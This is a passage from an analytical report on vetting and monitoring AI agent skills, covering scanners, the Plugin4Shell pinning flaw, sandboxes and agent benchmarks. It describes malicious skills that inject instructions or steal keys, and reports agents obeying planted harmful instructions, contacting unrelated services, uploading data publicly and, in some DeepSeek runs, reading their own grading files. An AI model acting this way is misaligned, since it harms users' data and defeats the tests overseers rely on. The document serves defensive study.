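Pattern rules search a skill's text and code for features associated with harm. The simplest rules look for a phrase or a command. Others trace data through a script and flag, for example, a password that is read on one line and sent to another machine ten lines later. If the invented `database-migration` skill passes, its files contain none of the listed features in a form the rules recognize.

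Malware scanning compares files with known malicious programs. VirusTotal, for example, submits a file to dozens of antivirus products, and a pass means none of them recognized anything. Most of the ClawHavoc skills contained instructions to install a program from elsewhere, so a scan limited to the skill's own folder might have found nothing.

A language model can review a skill by reading its instructions as prose and judging whether they suit the skill's purpose. It can flag an instruction that no rule covers, such as a request for email access in a database skill. A pass reflects only one model's judgment, and another model may reject the same skill.

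A comparison of stated purpose with behavior starts from two lists. Let D(s) be the capabilities that skill s declares in its documentation and I(s) those that its code implements. Each capability is a resource paired with a kind of access, such as "project files, read". The capabilities to worry about are

hidden(s) = capabilities in I(s) that are not in D(s)

Suppose the documentation for `database-migration` lists reading project files and changing the test database, but the skill's checking script also sends data to an outside address. Then hidden(s) contains the undeclared access "internet, send". If hidden(s) is empty, the documentation lists every resource the code uses, though the code may still misuse them.

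Declared permissions are a skill's own list of the access it needs. A reviewer can compare the list with the task and reject a spreadsheet skill whose list includes access to the whole disk. The list limits what the skill can do only if the agent's software or the operating system enforces it while the task runs.

A signature establishes who published a skill. The publisher computes a fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files. A valid signature doesn't show that the skill is correct. If Brown signed his budget skill, the signature would remain valid after the university's rates expired. Anyone who steals the key can also use it to sign malicious skills.

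Pinning ties an installation to the version that somebody reviewed. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, gives every snapshot of a project a 40-character code computed from its contents and history. A marketplace can list a skill under that code, and any later change to the files produces a different code. If the installer checks the files it received against the listed code, a match shows that the user has the reviewed version.

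### A baseline test of ClawHub's checks

In May 2026, Saha and colleagues built a local copy of ClawHub's checks, which combined pattern rules, a language model reviewer and a VirusTotal scan. The copy classed a skill as malicious if any of the three checks rated it malicious, as suspicious if the worst verdict was "suspicious", and as clean only if all three found nothing.

The researchers began with 100 popular skills from ClawHub and kept the 47 that were in English and passed all three checks. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote two harmful instructions for each skill, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Each instruction was a single direct sentence related to the skill's purpose. This produced 94 skills with an openly malicious instruction.

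The pipeline rated 68.2% of the 94 openly malicious skills as malicious and the rest, about 30 skills, as suspicious. According to the researchers, ClawHub blocks only skills with a malicious verdict and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. Under that policy, about 32% of the openly malicious skills would have stayed on the registry, as would a larger share of the skills with disguised instructions.

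The checks detected every direct attack, but the blocking policy still let a third of them through. Saha and colleagues recommend treating suspicious verdicts more strictly. It is unclear how many legitimate skills this would block, because the test set contained none that could trigger a false alarm. The selection step excluded 53 of the 100 popular skills, either because they weren't in English or because at least one check had flagged them. If many were excluded because they were flagged, blocking every suspicious skill would remove a good part of what people use.

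### SkillSpector

SkillSpector is a free scanner from NVIDIA for checking a skill before installing it. It looks for problems such as risky instructions, excessive permissions and code that does more than the skill's description says, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*. According to the project's documentation, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the version available in May 2026 searched for 64 patterns in 16 categories and looked up the packages a skill uses in a public database of known vulnerabilities. In an optional second stage, a language model reviewed the findings and discarded false alarms.

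The scanner reports mismatches between the permissions a skill declares and those its code uses. It calculates a risk score by adding 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high one, 10 for each medium one and 5 for each low one, then multiplying the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. It labels skills that score up to 20 "safe" and advises against installing any that score above 50.

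An honest skill can easily exceed that limit. Take an invented skill that deploys a website. It reads a cloud password (25 points), contacts an outside address (10) and starts another program (25):

(25 + 10 + 25) × 1.3 = 78

The skill needs all three actions to do its job, but without the second stage, the policy check would recommend against installing it. The language model is used to recognize such cases.

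NVIDIA puts the precision (the share of flags that are correct) at about 87% with the second stage, but the documentation doesn't describe a test behind this figure. The tool is based on the survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose pipeline had a precision of 86.7%. NVIDIA may have reused that figure, which comes from an earlier program with an older language model. NVIDIA also says the scanner may miss problems in languages other than English, can't read text in images or compiled code, and never runs the skill.

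### SkillProbe

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, describe an auditing system in which several language model agents divide the work. It has three phases:

1. The first looks for malicious patterns, dangerous packages and unreasonable permission requests. One objection from any checker is enough to block the skill.
2. The second extracts the declared and implemented capabilities and compares them, as in the formula above. It distinguishes a full match from declaring too much, declaring too little, and a mixture of both.
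3. The third looks for dangerous combinations with other skills. It labels what each skill puts out and what it is sensitive to, then applies nine rules, one of which pairs a skill that outputs private data with one that sends data over the network. An agent must quote the code or text behind every problem it reports.

The final verdict is approved, conditional or rejected. "Conditional" covers minor discrepancies and anything that needs a person to look at it.

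In March 2026, the researchers used Nex-N1, an open model, to audit the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The model approved 247 (9.9%) with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones, and gave 759 (30.4%) a conditional verdict. These verdicts cover the whole sample, so it rejected none. The paper concludes that more than 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure counts the 59.8% approved with minor findings as failures. More usefully, the paper reports that the conditional share stayed between 20% and 35% from the most downloaded skills to the least, so popularity did not predict the verdict.

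The verdict depended heavily on the model. The team had eight models audit the same 20 skills:

| Model | Conditional verdicts | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 229 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 87 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 222 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 171 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10% | 19 seconds |
| Nex-N1 | 10% | 39 seconds |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 5% | 120 seconds |
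| Nex-N1.1 | 5% | 282 seconds |

When eight models audited 20 skills with SkillProbe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to nine and GPT-5.2-Codex to one. Guo and colleagues call Sonnet the strictest auditor, but its extra objections could be real problems or false alarms. Nobody had labelled the skills beforehand, so the experiment can't show which model was right, and SkillProbe has no measured accuracy. The only skill all eight models objected to was an image tool called `nano-banana-pro`. Their agreement is better evidence than a single verdict, although models can share a mistake.

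The result for combinations of skills is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers linked any two risky skills that shared a type of risk. This produced 75,373 links that joined 499 skills into a single network, which they interpret as a danger spread across the whole registry. Linking skills this way makes large groups unavoidable, even if no user ever installs two of the linked skills together.

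### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner can be accurate on each skill and still be wrong in most of its alarms, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. All these numbers are invented:

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |
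| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

19 / (19 + 499) = 3.7%

Reviewing all 518 flagged skills at 15 minutes each would take about 130 hours and find 19 malicious ones. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would also block 499 harmless ones. For half the flags to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only 19 of the 9,980 harmless skills, or about 0.2%.

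The rate of 20 in 10,000 is close to the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed across two registries. At the 1.9% that Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, about 27% of the same scanner's flags would be right. Precision therefore depends on the collection being scanned. The 86.7% precision that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported comes from a sample in which almost a third of the skills had a vulnerability. If their pipeline had the same error rates when looking for something present in 0.2% of skills, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

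A second check on the flagged skills can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes are independent, about 18 of the 19 malicious skills and 25 of the 499 harmless ones stay flagged, so 42% of the remaining flags are correct. This is why scanners such as SkillSpector use two stages. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same suspicious-looking code, such as a script that reads a password, may trigger both scanners. The second check works better when it uses different information, such as the surrounding software project, which Holzbauer and colleagues used.

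The scanner is still useful despite its low precision. A skill it passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 500 before the scan. A company that needs only 300 skills and can choose among substitutes may reasonably refuse every flagged skill. An open registry can't do this so easily because it has to treat authors fairly, which helps explain why it would publish suspicious skills with a warning.

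### The version checked and the version run

Every check so far examines a skill's files at one moment. The cloned Paperclip skills were harmless when first listed but stole keys six days later. Pinning is the usual defense against such a change, but in September 2026 it was found to have a flaw in four leading coding agents.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed on September 17 a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins, the bundles that can contain skills. Each agent requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install other code while the pin still appeared to be in force. The user did not have to click anything, and the code ran with the user's access to files and company systems.

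The attacker needed control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the author turns hostile, a thief steals the maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. AIR reports 925 skills in use whose repositories had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. In the same article, AIR advertises the marketplace and filter it sells for such add-ons, and the "millions of agents" in its headline had the flaw but are not known to be victims. But two vendors changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

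The repair is small. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent has to identify the version on the disk and stop if it differs from the pinned version. Only the agent's maker can add this step, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. AIR found that a marketplace could reduce the risk but not remove it.

AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared their responses with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

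| Agent | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes mentions it, and AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no mention of the missing check in GitHub's list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on August 4 that it was retiring the product |

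Users of the first two agents are protected if they have updated, but Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 list nine other changes and omit this one. By September 18, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public catalog companies use to track vulnerabilities. A company that relies on such notices to decide when to update would not have known to do so until AIR published. Meanwhile, GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in its repository.

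The flaw also matters for skills because vendors increasingly distribute them in plugins. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format for packaging skills with MCP servers, published in August with Microsoft, OpenAI and others. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November GitHub gave administrators a setting that lets Copilot users add skills only through plugins. A single route is easier to inspect than loose folders from many places, but it also makes the company more dependent on the pin. Before turning on the setting, an administrator should confirm that Copilot now checks the pin.

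Even when pinning a skill works, it keeps only the skill's own files from changing. The web pages, unpinned packages and MCP server instructions that the skill may load later can still change.

### OWASP's recommendations and current practice

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has a project on agent skills. Its *Skill Development Best Practices*, last updated in March 2026, tells authors to request as few permissions as possible and to name specific folders and addresses. It also tells them to specify exact versions of the packages they use, run a scanner, have someone review the skill's security, and sign the skill before publishing it.

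Its most distinctive proposal concerns installers, which may change an agent's settings and standing instructions as well as copy a skill. Before writing anything, an installer should produce a plan that lists the skills, settings files, outside commands and network addresses involved, so that the user or an administrator can refuse. Afterwards, someone should be able to match every change to an item in the plan, because a malicious installer could leave something out. This check could expose a change to the agent's standing instructions like the one in Zenity's research.

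Registries enforce few checks on skills before installation. The ClawHavoc attackers needed only a week-old GitHub account to publish on ClawHub. ClawHub has since added scanning, but in March Guo and colleagues described it as happening after publication, and OWASP wants it done before. Skills.sh has a section for audits, and the two registries that Liu and colleagues surveyed required no security review.

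In October 2026, security guidance for the Agent Skills standard was still only an item on a proposed roadmap. The format also lacks separate fields for the version, publisher and permissions, which OWASP recommends and includes in its sample header for an OpenClaw skill. Authors can put these details in the standard's metadata field, but the standard gives agents no rule for acting on them.

Adding the fields would be easy, but agreeing on what they mean would take longer. The same OWASP sample grants general outbound network access, although the guide recommends naming specific addresses. A permission list would work across more than 70 platforms only if every platform interprets each entry the same way and enforces it. Signatures raise a similar question of who vouches that a key belongs to a particular company. The best first step is probably to require a version number and a fingerprint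 of the files, since these don't require judging whether anyone is trustworthy and would let a user's tools act on a warning about a particular version.

### Passing every rule with a wrong skill

The faulty version of `database-migration` removes the fax column and then makes the backup. Its code contains no suspicious pattern and no malware. Both steps appear in the documentation and the script, so hidden(s) is empty. The faulty version needs the same permissions as the correct one. Its author can sign it, a marketplace can pin it, and an agent can install exactly the reviewed files. If SkillSpector found no other problems, it would give the skill 0 points and label it "safe".

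A language model reviewer might notice the order of the steps if its instructions told it to look for mistakes as well as threats. It is less likely to catch the problem in the workflow template that Han and colleagues tested, because the template's folder is the right one for most projects. A policy check gives one verdict on a skill's files, so when a skill is correct for one user's task but not for another's, the verdict will be wrong for one of them.

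Organizations can narrow the gap by writing rules about their own work. A company could reject any skill that deletes data without first backing it up, which would stop the faulty migration skill. A university could require every budget skill to state the date its rates expire. Such rules are worth having where a mistake is serious and easy to describe, but somebody has to think of the mistake first. The backup rule, for example, would accept a skill that backs up the wrong table.

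## Monitoring an agent while it uses a skill

No check made before a task starts can establish what an agent will do with a skill in a particular project. Task-level monitoring means observing and limiting what an agent does while it carries out a task with a skill, and testing the result. It has five parts:

- Limiting what the agent can reach, for example to one folder and one database.
- Approving consequential actions, such as deleting data, before the agent takes them.
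- Recording what the agent does, including the programs it starts.
- Testing the result with a verifier.
- Tracing a fault back to the skill, so that a curator can correct the library.

### One task through all five parts

In a hypothetical example, an engineer types, "Remove the fax column from the customer table, and keep a backup that we can restore." The agent loads the faulty version of `database-migration`, which removes the column before making the backup.

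The company has given the agent a copy of the project folder and an account on a test database, with no access to the real one. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task requires. But *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) warns that agents often have unrestricted use of the command line, so one malicious command could send out a company's credentials or delete its production database. The sandboxes built into coding agents are stricter. Their standard settings let an agent write inside its workspace but restrict network access and writing elsewhere (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *AgentSpy*, 2026).

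Before the agent removes the column, its software pauses and asks for approval. The engineer sees that the command applies to the test database and reasonably approves it. A log records the skill's version and the time of every command. It shows that the column was removed at 10:02 and the backup was made at 10:03, but nobody has a reason to read it yet.

If the verifier doesn't check what the backup contains, the work passes, and the agent may then repeat the same steps on the real database. A better verifier restores the backup into an empty database and checks for the fax numbers. It finds none, so the task fails while the real data are still intact.

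To find the cause, the engineer resets the test database and runs the task again without the skill. This time the agent makes the backup first and passes. The two logs differ in the order of the steps, and the wrong order comes from the skill's instructions. After repeating the comparison to rule out chance, the engineer reports the fault to the library's curator.

### What an agent's own log leaves out

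Agent software usually logs the model's reasoning, its actions and the output it received. If the agent runs a script, the log records the command but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. An engineer who approves a script such as `check_migration.py` isn't shown which files it will open or which computers it will contact either.

Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy, which runs the agent in a disposable virtual machine and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The record covers every program the agent starts and doesn't depend on the agent's own description of what it did.

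The researchers first used it on 77 SkillsBench tasks, running the Codex agent with three models released in July and August 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two researchers read the records for these 88 combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18.2%). In eight combinations, the agent had contacted an irrelevant outside service.

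Much of this activity was probably harmless, such as an unnecessary web search. But the same habit can expose private data even when no skill is malicious. The researchers cite a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded it to a public website to get an address that its browser tool could cite. A limit on outgoing connections could have prevented the upload.

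In six combinations, all with DeepSeek, the agent read the files used to grade it. Tests that the agent can read are no longer an independent check, so they should be kept where the agent can't access them.

The records also showed that an agent can pass a task without following the skill. One task was to find the invented entries in a list of citations, and its skill told the agent to verify each entry's identifier. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash searched for titles instead, found no exact match for three entries with odd-looking identifiers, and declared them invented. It was right and passed all nine tests. On another list, an agent using the same shortcut could declare a genuine citation invented.

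A second experiment tested whether fixed rules could detect attacks in these records. The rules flag four kinds of action: reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting unapproved addresses. The researchers chose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it was easy to attack, and ran it five times on each of five tasks with a malicious skill. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and the rules flagged 14 of those 18. They flagged none of the 32 runs without harmful behavior, 25 of which used the skill with the malicious instruction removed.

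These are good results, but 32 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% (at 95% confidence). The rules are based on actions and not on the model's reasoning, so using an older model matters less here than in tests of whether a model recognizes an attack.

AgentSpy lets an attack run to completion inside its virtual machine, which is useful for testing a new skill. A sandbox in daily use should instead block the first forbidden action. Blocking protects the user but prevents anyone from observing what the skill would have done next.

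### Whether agents notice unsafe skills

Agents would need fewer outside controls if they recognized and refused harmful instructions. In February, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 202 pairs of a task and a harmful instruction placed in a skill. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent carried out the harmful instruction.

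Some of the instructions, such as destroying the user's files, were ones no agent should follow. In single runs, the attack success rate was 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 18.3% for GPT-5.2, 46.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The smallest Claude model resisted best, so resistance did not simply rise with ability.

Other instructions were acceptable in some companies and harmful in others, such as copying each finished document to a particular server. Without any guidance, agents followed these in 41% to 79% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers then added a written policy that either forbade the action or authorized it. These are the averages for GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini:

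| Policy given to the agent | Runs in which it carried out the instruction |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% |
| Action authorized | 43.1% |

Agents took the action less often when it was forbidden, but they still did so in about a quarter of runs. Authorizing the action did not make them more likely to take it, although taking it was then the correct behavior. A company that needs a rule obeyed should therefore enforce it in software outside the model. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted, giving each one the least access it needs, and requiring authorization for actions that affect the outside world.

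*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, presents a broader test. It includes 110 tasks built from real malicious skills, many of which also do useful work. A language model reads the full record of each run and scores separately whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognized the threat and whether it completed the legitimate task. The unsafe outcome rate is the share of tasks that score 0.5 or less out of 1 for preventing harm.

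The researchers ran twelve models in OpenClaw, using the skills in their original form and in a harder form whose harmful part was only in the bundled scripts. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Unsafe outcomes, original form | Unsafe outcomes, harder form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15.7% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7% | 51.0% |
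| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29.4% | 82.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 20.8% | 61.8% |

Most of the models recognized a threat when it was written in the instructions but missed it when it was in a script. Opus 4.6 was the main exception, and it still completed the legitimate task in 84.3% of the harder cases, so it did not stay safe merely by refusing to work. Opus 4.6 also judged every model, including itself, so a different judge should check its lead. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests that they come from 51 of the 110 tasks.

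The team also tested three free security add-ons for OpenClaw with five open models on the harder skills. The unsafe outcome rate fell in nine of the 15 combinations, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The best add-on, Shield, lowered the average rate from 72.6% to 66.7%. Repeated runs of this type of test had standard deviations of about 4 points for one model and 10 for another, so several of these changes could be due to chance. Fixed limits on access are a safer foundation than an add-on that must recognize each attack.

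Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those in either test, so the rates are out of date for today's agents. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 on the harder skills shows how much a newer model can improve. But even a rate of 15.7% is too high for an agent with access to customer data.

### Why passing a test can hide a doubled cost

A pass/fail test checks the result, not the tokens or time used to produce it. Suppose an agent adds a last-login column using 400,000 tokens and six minutes without a skill, and 900,000 tokens and 13 minutes with one. If both runs produce the same file, the test gives them the same verdict.

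Operators need to record how many tokens each run uses, but they also need a reference run of the same task to judge whether that number is too high. Without one, they can't tell from a log showing 900,000 tokens that 400,000 would have been enough. A cheaper method is to raise an alert when a run uses far more tokens than similar past runs. This can catch an agent stuck in a loop, but not a skill that has doubled the token use of every run since the company installed it, because the past runs used for comparison are inflated too.

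One slow run is weak evidence against a skill. When Bühler and colleagues timed the same agent on the same task ten times, the standard deviation of the run time ranged from 7% to 85% of the median, depending on the task and model. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs with the skill and several without it.

### How SkillTriage finds the cause

Reading the records of a bad run and a better one can take an engineer a long time. SkillTriage, a tool by Dong and colleagues, automates this step. It grew out of their study of 307 harmful cases and uses the same list of causes, which includes a missing feature, a file in the wrong place and too much testing.

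1. The tool collects the task, the skill, the test results and the records of both runs, and checks that there is enough evidence to compare.
2. It looks for differences that could explain the outcome. For a failure, it compares where the two runs wrote their files, what software they installed, and what they built or left out. For a costly success, it divides each run into phases such as exploring, building and testing, and compares the tokens and time spent on each.
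3. A language model chooses the cause that best explains the difference. It cites the part of the skill or the step in the record that supports its choice, and suggests a repair.

In the net-exports task, for example, only the reference run multiplies by 100, so the tool should report a wrongly implemented requirement.

In the evaluation, GPT-5.5 judged each case three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. That answer matched the cause that people had assigned in 111 of 125 failures (88.8%) and 132 of 182 cost increases (72.5%). Always guessing the most common cause would have scored 36.8% on each set. In many of its errors, GPT-5.5 chose a closely related cause. For example, it sometimes labelled a missing function as a mistake in the code around it. Cost increases were harder to classify because one slow run can have several causes, such as a package repair in the middle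 of a long series of tests.

SkillTriage's main limitation is that it needs a pair of runs that somebody has already confirmed as a case of harm by a skill. It explains what went wrong but does not establish that the skill was responsible. The evaluation contained only confirmed cases, so it doesn't show how often the tool would attribute a chance failure to a sound skill. The team that built the tool also provided the human labels.

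Getting both runs can be difficult outside a laboratory. The engineer in the fax example could reset a test database and start again, but once a live system has changed, a fair second run requires a saved copy of the starting state. The log must also show which skill files the agent used, because a skill it never opened is unlikely to explain the result. In 14 of the 88 successful combinations that Bühler and colleagues examined, at least one run ignored some or all of the skill files.

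### Harm that monitoring misses

Least privilege limits an agent to the actions its task needs, but some of those actions can still do harm. In the fax example, the damage comes from the order of two permitted steps, which a list of permissions doesn't restrict. Similarly, a skill for sending invoices needs permission to send email, and an email sent to the wrong address can expose a customer's details without breaking any rule.

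Tests miss problems that their writers did not think to check for, such as expired rates in the budget skill. Conditions stated in the task are easier to monitor. Dong and colleagues recommend that agent software guard the file locations named in a task, which could have caught many of the 24 failures where the output was in the wrong place.

Damage can also appear after monitoring has stopped. In all four attacks that AgentSpy's rules missed, the skill changed a setting inside the project folder, where the agent had permission to write, and the change would do harm only if someone later sent code to the attacker's address. Comparing the project's settings before and after the task would reveal such a change, but a reviewer would still have to recognize it as wrong. Mistakes can have delayed effects too. An unusable backup does no harm until somebody needs it, perhaps long after the agent's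 logs are gone.

Approval fails when people give it by habit. Suppose an engineer receives 60 requests a day and should refuse one in 3,000. On average, 50 working days pass between requests that should be refused, and few people will read the 3,000th request as carefully as the first. If the software required approval only for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders, and these made up two of the 60, the engineer would see 100 requests in the same period. On average, one of those would still be the request to refuse, provided the software had classified it correctly.

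Removing approvals altogether would be risky even in a library free of malicious skills, because an agent might still guess which records to delete when it should ask someone. AgentCanary includes 55 tasks with no attacker, in which the request is ambiguous or the action can't be undone. The rate of unsafe outcomes on these tasks ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

### Does a sandbox make vetting unnecessary?

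Some developers may reasonably prefer running skills in a good sandbox to reviewing each one. A sandbox applies the same limits to every skill, including one with a previously unknown attack, and developers don't have to judge its author's intent. If the agent has no secrets, no network connection and only a disposable copy of the files, a malicious skill can do little more than damage that copy. Building one such environment is far less work than reviewing thousands of skills.

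A sandbox can limit theft and destruction, but it doesn't make the agent's output correct. The net-exports calculation would still be wrong by a factor of 100 in a perfectly sealed environment. People run agents to use the results, so the spreadsheet eventually leaves the sandbox and someone relies on it. Changed settings and faulty code can leave with a project in the same way.

Useful work also requires openings in the sandbox. A skill that deploys a website needs a key and a connection to the hosting company, and a database change must eventually reach the real database. Each opening restores some of the risk that the sandbox removed. The permissions a skill declares can help a company decide which openings to allow, but somebody has to judge whether the skill should have them.

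A sandbox can still reduce the vetting a skill needs. If an agent drafts a chart from public data and a person checks it, a tight sandbox and a quick look at the skill are probably enough. If the agent's work goes straight into a payroll system, the company should test the skill on payroll tasks first, because the sandbox won't check whether the salaries are correct.
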